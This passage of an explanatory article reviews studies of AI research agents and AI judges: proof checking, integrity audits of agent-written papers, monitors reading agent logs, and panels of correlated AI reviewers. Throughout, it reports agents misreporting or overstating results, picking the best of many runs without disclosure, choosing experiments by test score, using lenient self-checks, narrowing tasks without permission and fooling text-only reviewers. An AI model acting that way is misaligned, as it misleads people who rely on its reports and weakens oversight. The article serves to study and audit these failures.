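equals zero at all 101 points, so it passes. At every other point between 0 and 1 it is negative. A finer grid would catch this function but not a similar one with faster waves. A search that rewards whatever passes will tend to find such functions if they score well on the rest of the problem.

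The remedy is an evaluator that checks the whole condition, for instance by requiring a proof that the function is never negative. Building one takes human effort before the search begins, which helps explain why AlphaEvolve's users spent months on their constraints and scoring rules. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) credits the success of search in mathematics and programming to verification that uses almost no resources. Such verification also gives an agent many more chances to find a gap in the evaluator, so a surprisingly good score is a reason to inspect the winning program by hand.

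### When models judge ordinary proofs

Most mathematics is still written in ordinary language, and a language model has to judge such a proof by reading it. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how well models do this. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt 80 recent problems from mathematical olympiads and similar contests. Human experts then spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. A step counted as correct only if it was properly justified and did not depend on an earlier mistake. The experts rejected 780 steps, and only four of Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were correct throughout.

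The team then asked 29 models to mark the same solutions. The table shows their balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50 per cent. The last column is calculated from the published averages, which give only an upper limit for the two best judges.

| Judge | Accuracy on single steps | Accuracy on whole solutions | Flawed solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 90% | At most 14% |
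| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 86% | At most 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71% | 78% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 59% | 80% |

Weak judges failed by approving nearly everything. In one solution, Gemini wrote that an equation held for all inputs but proved it for only one, and a mid-sized model from ByteDance accepted the step. Judges did better when they reasoned longer before giving a verdict, but taking a majority vote of up to 16 quick verdicts from one small model barely helped.

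On most problems, the three models that wrote the solutions graded a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had got right when writing them, so checking was easier than solving. But Gemini missed more mistakes in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. It may have favoured its own work, or its mistakes may have been subtler, since GPT-5 also had the most trouble catching them. Either way, a model's approval of its own proof was much weaker evidence than a pass from Lean.

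Contest problems at least have clear wording and known solutions. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng and colleagues at Google (January 2026) tried 700 questions listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Their system wrote solutions and used a language model to filter out bad ones, after which human experts graded 200 of the survivors:

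| Experts' verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading of the question that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 |

More than two-thirds of the solutions that the model had approved were wrong, and only 13 (6.5 per cent) answered the intended question. Some of those 13 were not new, because the literature already contained solutions that the database had missed. The 50 misreadings are like the zero in the Fermat example, but in ordinary language. The wording of a problem allowed an easy interpretation, and the system solved that one.

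The First Proof challenge tested whether developers could tell which of their models' proofs were right. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. They had proved the answers but not released them. OpenAI first considered six of its model's answers likely to be correct, then concluded that one of the six was probably wrong. Google's agent, Aletheia, answered six questions and offered no solution to the other four. Most of the experts consulted judged all six answers correct, though they disagreed about one. Ten questions are too few to compare the systems, but an agent that declines to answer when it has no good proof saves experts a lot of reading.

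### What newer models have changed

All these judges are now out of date, and newer ones probably miss fewer mistakes. More importantly, agents can increasingly translate their proofs into Lean, so nobody has to rely on a model's opinion of the argument. In May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about points at distance one from each other, nine mathematicians checked the proof, as Tech Jack Solutions reports. In September, GPT-6 Astra wrote and verified the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

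Formalising proofs is also getting cheaper. Researchers at Anthropic used three personal subscriptions to formalise a well-known theorem about sums of three primes in three days. The company also reports that Claude now formalises parts of a proof while still looking for the rest, which helps it catch wrong ideas early.

A Lean check would have stopped the 137 Erdős solutions with flawed proofs, but the 50 that correctly answered the wrong question could all have passed if the agent had also translated the question into Lean.

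## Does the agent's report tell people what was actually done and found?

Someone who wants to rely on a Lean proof can ignore the agent's account and read the theorem. In most other research, people read only the agent's account, which can be wrong even when the search went well. The company with the letter-sorter, for example, saw neither the discarded changes nor the code of the change it received.

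An agent's report on the letter-sorter could mislead the company in four ways:

- **Error.** The agent reports 446 correct letters, but copied the number from the record of a different change.
- **Overstatement.** After testing on 500 letters from one company, the agent concludes that averaging two classifiers works better for business letters in general.
- **Undisclosed selection.** The 446 is correct, but the agent leaves out that it was the best of sixteen attempts.
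- **Fabrication.** The agent invents the result of a test on letters from another branch.

A careful reader can often spot an overstatement in the report itself. People usually find the other faults only by comparing the report with the agent's files, and even then they can seldom tell whether the agent invented a false statement or made a mistake. For example, an agent that describes a test that never ran may have made up the result, or it may have planned the test and not noticed that it failed to start.

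### Fifteen problems set by scientists

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) compared agents' papers with the files behind them. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, set 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Each problem was a follow-up to a paper by the scientist who set it, and came with a list of conditions that a good follow-up had to meet. Nine agents received these conditions and the original papers, code and data. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers restarted them for up to five rounds so that they could review and improve their work.

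Each of the 135 resulting papers went through three checks. The integrity check compared the paper with the agent's code and logs, the completeness check looked for the required files, and the third tested whether the work met the scientist's standard. No paper passed all three, and 114 failed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, never passed it.

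The table shows how many papers had each type of integrity fault. A paper can have several.

| Fault | Three agents that sometimes passed (45 papers) | Other six agents (90 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Paper does not match the code | 10 | 80 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 8 | 77 |
| False claims of completed work | 7 | 61 |
| Held-out data used in development | 5 | 18 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 0 | 21 |
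| Misreported results for the method used as a comparison | 0 | 15 |
| Results typed into the code and presented as computed | 0 | 2 |

A single fault was enough to fail a paper. *Beyond fabrication*, a follow-up by Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), counted 2,376 verdicts on individual integrity items in the benchmark's data, or about 18 per paper. If faults were independent, an agent that passed each item 98 per cent of the time, as GPT-6 Astra did, would pass all 18 on about 70 per cent of its papers. At 90 per cent per item, roughly the rate for Opus 5.5, only 15 per cent of papers would pass. The all-or-nothing rule therefore makes the gap between these two agents look larger than it is. The other six agents still had no passes when Lee and colleagues required only 90 per cent of the items, so the rule does not explain their results.

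Many of the faults were small inaccuracies. In examples Alfaqeeh and colleagues quote from the verdicts, one agent reported 400 rounds of training where the logs show 320, another reported ten repeated runs when it had done nine, and a third described a model term that its final simulation never used. Lee and colleagues call the 114 papers "not honest", which goes further than the evidence, because a mismatch between a paper and its files does not show why the agent wrote what it did. The study is strong evidence of widespread error and overstatement, but the clearest sign of fabrication, results typed into the code, appeared in only two papers.

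### A checker that copied the agent's mistake

One case from the benchmark shows how an agent can falsely report that its work is complete without inventing anything. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, but this checker took its list of experiments from the launcher instead of the original plan. The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started, and the agent kept trusting the checker in later reviews.

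To catch the missing runs, the checker needed a list of expected runs that did not depend on the launcher, because a list that did could omit the same runs. Ideally, somebody would have finalized that list before the agent wrote any code.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found this kind of lenient self-checking in 58. In 34, the agent noticed that it had not met a requirement but wrote up the shortfall instead of trying to fix it. In 21, it narrowed the task without permission.

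An agent that writes up a shortfall has done poor research, but its report isn't false. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, developed a method that missed its target for learning from little data and did worse than the existing method on all three new materials. The agent acknowledged this and wrote its paper about the disappointing results. Its readers would learn what happened, even though the scientist did not get the method they wanted.

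### GPT-6 Astra as judge and contestant

GPT-6 Astra graded all 135 papers, including its own, four times each. A paper passed an item only if at least three of the four verdicts were favourable. The two OpenAI agents came first and second, so the judge may have favoured its own work or that of a related model.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by having Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers again, with the same instructions and rubric. The table shows the average share of integrity items that each judge marked as failed.

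| Papers written by | GPT-6 Astra as judge | Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic models | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Models with downloadable weights | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges put the three groups in the same order, so favouritism by GPT-6 Astra is unlikely to explain OpenAI's lead. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's models, though that difference between groups could be due to chance. It was also more lenient overall, passing 12 of the 30 papers on integrity while GPT-6 Astra passed 6, so the figure of 114 failures depends on the judge. We can't simply double the number of passes for the whole benchmark, because the sample deliberately included a larger share of papers that had passed.

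Lee and colleagues also compared the grading with human opinion by giving the scientists anonymous papers that three of the agents had written as follow-ups to the scientists' own. The rubric verdicts agreed with all 41 of the scientists' comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal, and with about 80 per cent of the weaknesses that both had considered. But Lee and colleagues asked about the quality of the science and didn't ask the scientists to compare the papers with the agents' files. The comparison is therefore good support for the verdicts on whether the research succeeded, but weak support for those on integrity.

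### Real numbers in the wrong place

In the follow-up, Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and checked them against the files by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or other numbers that did not report a result. The files supported 158 of the remaining 211. Another 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and 6 did not appear at all.

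One agent reported a score for its new method that came from the method it was trying to beat. Another reported a standard deviation as an average error. In a third paper, the only match for the figure given for extra computation was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds.

After adjusting for how they chose the numbers, the researchers estimate that 81 per cent of unsupported numbers come from the wrong place in the agent's own files. This suggests that most unsupported numbers are errors rather than inventions. Even the six missing numbers may not be invented, since an agent may have calculated a value while writing and not saved it. The finding doesn't cover descriptions of work that never took place, because the researchers labelled only numbers. For someone deciding whether to adopt a method, a score copied from the wrong experiment can also be as misleading as an invented one.

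Searching the agent's files for a reported number is an unreliable way to check a report. In the hand-labelled samples, 87 to 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers passed this test. Thousands of results can include almost any short number by coincidence.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to it in the files. If C is the set of words around the number and E is the set of words in the label, the score is

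score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

where |C ∩ E| counts the words they share and |C ∪ E| counts all the different words in either set. If the paper has six relevant words, the label has four and they share three, there are seven different words and the score is 3/(√7 × √6), or 0.46. The program requires at least 0.12. It then repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, and certifies the real one only if it scores higher than all ten.

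The program certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those were right. Of the 126 it did not certify, 80 also had proper support. A certificate is therefore good evidence that a number comes from the right experiment, but a missing certificate does not suggest that the number is false. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, accepted nearly all the supported numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the program. On numbers not used for tuning, the two methods together accepted 52, of which 51 were right.

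Across 99 papers, the program certified on average 76 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8 to 17 per cent for each of the other agents. GPT-6 Astra's figure is particularly uncertain because only four of its papers were in the comparison. Opus 5.5 scored 14 per cent, although it had done well on the integrity check, which includes only two or three items per paper about where numbers come from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 may report its headline results carefully and the rest less so, but they would need more hand-labelled numbers to confirm this.

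### Choosing the best result and leaving out the rest

A report whose numbers are all real can pass all these checks and still mislead if the agent has left out the attempts that went badly. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two research systems, Agent Laboratory and version 2 of The AI Scientist, choose their results in a way that would cause this problem. The systems had to classify sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, a task the researchers invented so that the models could not have seen it in training.

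The researchers took five experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst. At first, the ranking was the same for training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score. A system that chose by validation score, as it should, would pick the same experiments both times.

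| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Test scores influenced both systems' choices, and The AI Scientist often followed them against all the other evidence. Choosing by test score turns the test data into a second selection set. A paper that then presents the winning score as an ordinary test result hides the upward bias that comes from picking the highest score (the winner's curse). The experiment examined how the systems choose, but did not measure how often their papers disclose the choice.

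Luo and colleagues did document missing disclosure in another part of the study. They flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the labels at random, so an accuracy much above 80 or 70 per cent respectively on the full test data would be suspicious. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist reported between 97 and 100 per cent. It got these scores by replacing the data with an easier set it had made or by using only part of the data, not by looking at the answers. Its papers sometimes failed to mention the change. Agent Laboratory made a similar change without disclosing it in two of its 20 runs.

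The findings sound more serious in press coverage than in the paper. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that Shah told a conference that the agents had fabricated results when experiments went badly. The paper supports only the narrower claim that the systems sometimes switched the data without saying so and chose results by their test scores. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, told *Science* that the core findings were worth taking seriously. Both systems ran on models that are now well over a year old.

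Newer agents have also hidden how they selected their results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise a case from InnovationEval, the October 2026 evaluation behind Owen's conclusion that AI cannot yet automate AI research. Agents carried out many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. Their reports mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although the records of their work show that they knew what they were doing. Once the evaluators removed selection that broke the rules, little of the claimed improvement remained. This is the clearest evidence of undisclosed selection in these studies, and the agents' awareness makes an innocent mistake less likely.

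### Unpublished questions and the original authors' verdict

An agent may report its results faithfully but draw conclusions that they do not support. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues found this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), using "shadow evaluations". They obtained the main research questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a conference paper, with $3,000 to spend on model use and further computing for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version.

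Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had read widely, run hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments. They started from sensible hypotheses, but dropped the ambitious ones after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked data. In the paper on unfamiliar data, the agent tried a few ways of detecting such data from signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal exists. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". A reader could find this overstatement without seeing the files.

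The agent's own reviewer had already found this problem. Each agent could send drafts to a separate copy of the model that was given only the finished paper, and over fifteen rounds of revision this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It objected that six failed statistics did not rule out every other signal. For the paper on personas, it identified that the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied, a problem the human expert later found too.

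The agents answered such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running the better experiments they needed. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, found so many caveats in it that it was often hard to tell what the agent had done.

The agents also used three outside reviewing tools. The most lenient one recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports, although the other reviews were much less favourable. Relying on the most favourable of several reviews inflates the verdict, much as the winner's curse inflates a score.

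Kirgis and colleagues searched the code and logs and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Some helper agents misreported results on five occasions, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught every one. The study is evidence of overstatement and poor judgement, but also some evidence against fabrication.

Two questions are a very small sample. The team repeated one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same faults, though this agent also found a realistic dataset that the first had missed. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's summary, acknowledges that two of the project's leaders were already known for their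 position in the debate about AI improving itself. They recruited collaborators with other views and released the reviews so that readers could judge for themselves.

The choice of model may matter more than any of this. The team planned to repeat the evaluations with newer models, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) shows how quickly results can become outdated. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research projects, Opus 4.8 scores 10 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 22 per cent, while Claude Fable 5.1 scores 53 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 65 per cent. Those tasks have automatic tests, so they measure whether an agent can carry out a defined analysis more than whether it draws sound conclusions from an open question. *Into the Unknown* is a better guide to how agents handle open questions. In that study, GPT-6 Astra described its work much more accurately than the older models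 did, but none of its 15 papers fully met the scientists' standard.

### What auditors find in logs and code

Luo and colleagues also measured how much seeing the agent's files helps an auditor, in this case the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each of four faults, the model examined 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The researchers had inserted some of the faults by hand because the systems did not produce enough of them.

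| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing measures of success | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did no better than chance when it saw only the paper. With the logs and code, it caught 78 per cent of the faults but raised a false alarm on 30 per cent of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, about 22 per cent of those it flagged would have it. An auditor of this quality can help decide which projects a person should examine, but its verdict is too unreliable to justify rejecting one.

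Auditors have since improved a great deal. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well AI systems find errors in papers that evaluate public policies. On a test with single errors, the best systems found about 30 per cent of the errors in early 2025 and 99 per cent in July 2026. The 99 per cent figure does not account for false alarms. If an agent's paper leaves out fifteen discarded attempts, even a better auditor can find them only in the agent's records. This is why Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require logs and code with every AI-generated paper.

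Complete records of an agent's work can run to thousands of steps, so people will probably need AI help to read them. In *RIDAR*, by Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), one model reads a record section by section to look for breaches of research integrity, and a second model checks each suspected breach and searches for any the first missed. On 60 records that human experts had marked, 87 per cent of the system's findings were correct, and it caught 83 per cent of the problems the experts had found.

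The team then applied it to 300 runs by six agents, including ones built on Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, and found at least one breach in 299 of them. That count includes small faults as well as serious ones, and with an average of 13 findings per run, nearly every run would have at least one. The types of breach are more informative. Misreported work and inflated claims about a project's contribution made up 58 per cent of the findings and were the two most common types in every group of tasks. The system calls the first type "scientific reporting manipulation", but it identifies the behaviour and cannot establish a motive.

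Siow and colleagues also used a simpler version of the system to monitor 60 runs and tell the agents about problems while they could still fix them. The average number of breaches left at the end of a run fell from 14.9 to 9.4, and some of the largest reductions were in invented or misused citations and misreported work. The number rose in eight runs, and the monitor had missed 85 per cent of the breaches left in those runs.

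## Do more AI reviewers make the choice more reliable?

A single AI monitor can miss many of an agent's faults. Adding more AI reviewers helps, and they cost little and can read a paper within minutes. But they tend to make the same mistakes, so adding them helps much less than it would if their mistakes were independent. One reviewer that runs the code can add more than many that only reread the text.

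### How much a panel of judges is worth

Suppose each of m judges scores a candidate with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of the average error is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, divided by m²:

(mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ²) / m² = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/m)

Adding judges shrinks (1 − r)/m but leaves r untouched. If r is 0.6, ten judges leave 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64 of one judge's error variance. Independent judges would leave 1/m, so these ten are worth 1/0.64, or about 1.6 independent judges. In general,

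equivalent number of independent judges = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

which can never exceed 1/r.

| Correlation of errors | 3 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Suppose ten judges predict how many more letters the letter-sorter will sort correctly after a change, and each is typically wrong by 10 letters. If their errors were independent, their average would typically be wrong by about 3 letters. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, the average would typically be wrong by 8 letters, and adding ninety more judges would only reduce that to 7.8.

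Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had been labelled by 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right for 72.0 per cent of the pairs, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. On two other sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member, although finding the best member takes labelled examples.

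All nine judges agreed on 319 of the pairs, and 9.1 per cent of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges had made independent errors, the figure would have been about 0.02 per cent. Some of the verdicts counted as wrong may have been defensible, because Kohli treated the most common human answer as correct and people often disagreed. But the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on the pairs where at least 80 per cent of people gave the same answer.

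In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, made up of five small open models with two prompts each. The ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Ignoring even this correlation can mislead someone comparing two systems. In the worst-affected category of questions, they drew many samples of 100 questions and had all ten judges vote on each question. A test that treated the 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79 per cent of the samples, compared with 52 per cent for a test that counted each question once. For mathematics questions, the choice of test made little difference.

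### Judges from different model families

Using models from different developers to avoid shared mistakes helps a judge catch an agent's errors. Lu and colleagues, whose formula predicts how much a model gains from having its answers checked, compared 37 open models on nine benchmarks. The gains were largest when the verifier came from a different model family, smaller when it came from the same family and smallest when a model checked itself. The more closely a verifier's own solutions resembled those it was checking, the more often it accepted wrong ones.

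Stronger models were better at checking answers from other model families, but more likely to accept their own wrong answers. One explanation is that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, so checking it again with the same model finds little. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of the answers from Qwen3 models, compared with 1 or 2 per cent for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Checking helped most with logic and mathematics, and least with factual questions, where the checker needs much the same knowledge as the model that answered.

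Choosing judges from different model families makes their errors only slightly more independent. In Kohli's panel, the errors of two models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agent built on Claude can still benefit from a judge built on another model, but a second and third outside judge may largely repeat what the first found.

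### Weighting the judges

An ordinary vote counts a poor judge as much as a good one. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built a system called Weaver that gives better verifiers more weight, using very few labelled examples to test them. It combines up to 33 open models, a mix of LLM judges and reward models. Weaver turns their scores into yes-or-no votes, drops the uninformative verifiers and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree.

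A simplified case with three verifiers shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose verifier i is right with probability aᵢ, whether the answer it checks is right or wrong, and that the verifiers make independent mistakes. Let eᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1, which is 0 for a verifier that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Two verifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = eᵢeⱼ

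If A and B agree on 74 per cent of answers, A and C on 66 per cent, and B and C on 62 per cent, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then e for verifier A is √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so A is right 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 per cent for B and 70 per cent for C. Each vote gets a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)), which is 2.20 for A, 1.39 for B and 0.85 for C, so B and C together can only just outvote A.

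Weaver solves a larger version of this problem for all its verifiers at once. To test it, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| How the final answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer, without checking | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Unweighted average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
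| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Weaver achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that a perfect verifier would have brought. However, its calculation assumes that the verifiers make independent mistakes, so it can overrate verifiers that make the same ones. If we replace B in the example with an exact copy of C, the two copies always agree, and each agrees with A 66 per cent of the time. The formula then rates both copies as perfect and A as only 66 per cent accurate, although A is still the best of the three.

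Kohli tried three weighting methods, one of which also estimates accuracy from agreement. That method and one that weights judges by their measured accuracy closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the real panel and one with independent errors. The third, which accounts for correlations between judges, closed 21 per cent of the gap on one set of questions but did worse than an ordinary vote on another. These results are compatible with Weaver's because its judges varied much more in accuracy. Weaver's verifiers differed by as much as 37.5 percentage points, so it could gain a lot by discounting the bad ones. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges had error rates between 28 and 36 per cent, which left little to gain from weighting. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also found that each extra verifier helped less, partly because the verifiers shared biases on hard questions.

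### What happened when 936 agents reviewed each other

These experiments used questions with known answers, but in *A Society of AI Scientists* (November 2026), Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues studied agents that reviewed new research. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that 35 laboratories ran 936 agents, about two-thirds of them built on Claude, for twelve weeks. People chose the broad topics and set the budgets. The agents chose the hypotheses, ran the experiments, discussed them in 229 chat rooms and posted 936 studies with code and data. Most of the experiments used small open language models, so other agents could rerun them.

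In the final week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal, which produced 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. If half of all papers had such a flaw, only 52 per cent of the papers that drew the objection would actually be flawed.

The objection to a corrected version could still be true, because the revisions had disclosed the limitation rather than removed it. But the agent that edited the journal concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Someone deciding whether to rely on a report needs to know whether a weakness was disclosed or hidden.

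A guest editor tested 276 of the referees' criticisms by running scripts on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The criticisms were therefore useful for deciding what to test but unreliable as judgments of the studies. Accepting every major criticism untested would, in about half the cases, have meant rejecting a conclusion that survived the test, and ignoring the minor ones would have missed 24 serious problems.

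Reading the code also worked better than reading the paper. When the referees stopped because their credit had run out, the agent editor examined the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, another gave a model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leaked answers, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 per cent, and the result was no longer statistically significant. Three submissions are a very small sample, but they show how much a text-only review can miss.

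### Right numbers, wrong conclusions

The agents were much better at checking numbers than at interpreting them. When agents recomputed main findings from the saved output files, they reproduced every claim they tested. But of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68 per cent presented the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. This is a mistake because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. If a test of 50 letters finds no clear difference between two classifiers, one may still be several percentage points better than the other. Rerunning such a test would reproduce the number without correcting the conclusion.

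Many of the agents also shared blind spots because they ran on the same families of models. Separately, the researchers tested 21 configurations of text-only judges on text with scrambled words, and all 21 failed.

That result makes the study's comparison with human papers harder to interpret, because it also relied on AI judges that read only the text. Two Gemini models rated 202 of the agents' papers and 202 similar human preprints without knowing who had written them. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives the average scores out of 10:

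| Quality | Agents' papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

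A comparison of content found a much larger gap in novelty. Among studies of continual learning, or training a model on new tasks without it losing old skills, about 90 per cent of the 166 human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20 per cent of the agents' 125 studies. A solution that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76 per cent of the human papers and 11 per cent of the agents' studies. The comparison favours people because leading conferences had accepted all the human papers, and conferences tend to select for new methods. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss, and it fits the earlier evidence that agents' ideas stay close to existing work.

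Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* points out that the experiment was also limited to computational research and relied on the laboratories' own reports of how much people had intervened.

### Why running the code adds more than another reading

All the referees of a paper read the same text. If the text doesn't mention that a program looked up the answers, none of them can learn this from reading it, however many there are. Their errors are therefore correlated even if the models have little in common. A referee that runs the program gets information the others don't have.

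The formula for combining judges shows how much this can be worth. Suppose ten judges read a description of a change to the letter-sorter, with a correlation of 0.6 between their errors. They leave 0.64 of one judge's error variance, and ninety more readers would reduce this only to 0.60. Now suppose the company instead adds one short test run, which is no more accurate than a single judge but whose errors are unrelated to the judges'. If the company weights the two sources by their accuracy, the remaining variance is

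1 / (1/0.64 + 1/1) = 0.39

Text-only review is also easy to fool. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes an experiment called BadScientist, in which agents wrote papers about experiments that never took place. AI review systems accepted up to 82 per cent of the papers. Other researchers have changed AI reviewers' scores by rewording a paper without changing its content.

Some systems now run computations as part of the review. In Fujimura's system, the reviewer is a model from a different family that repeats the study's computations using the saved records, which adds new evidence. The agent then revises its paper. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out that nobody reruns most published computational results, because it takes a person days or weeks. Agents have already tried to reproduce calculations from more than a hundred published papers.

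Rerunning the same program on the same data will usually repeat the same bug, much as Fable 5's completeness checker repeated the omission in its launcher, so a rerun is not necessarily an independent check. A reviewer learns more by writing its own test, as the guest editor did, or by using new data.

### Whether stronger judges solve the problem

Most of the judges in these studies were weaker than the best models of late 2026. Times Higher Education reports that Ahmad and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer coding and execution errors, but still think that original questions and lasting conclusions depend on people.

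Stronger models are clearly better individual judges, but their remaining mistakes may overlap more. Hossain and colleagues tested this on 400 pairs of answers, with one in each pair known to be better. The six leading models in the table are GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three Gemini models.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
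|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All six plus the five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |
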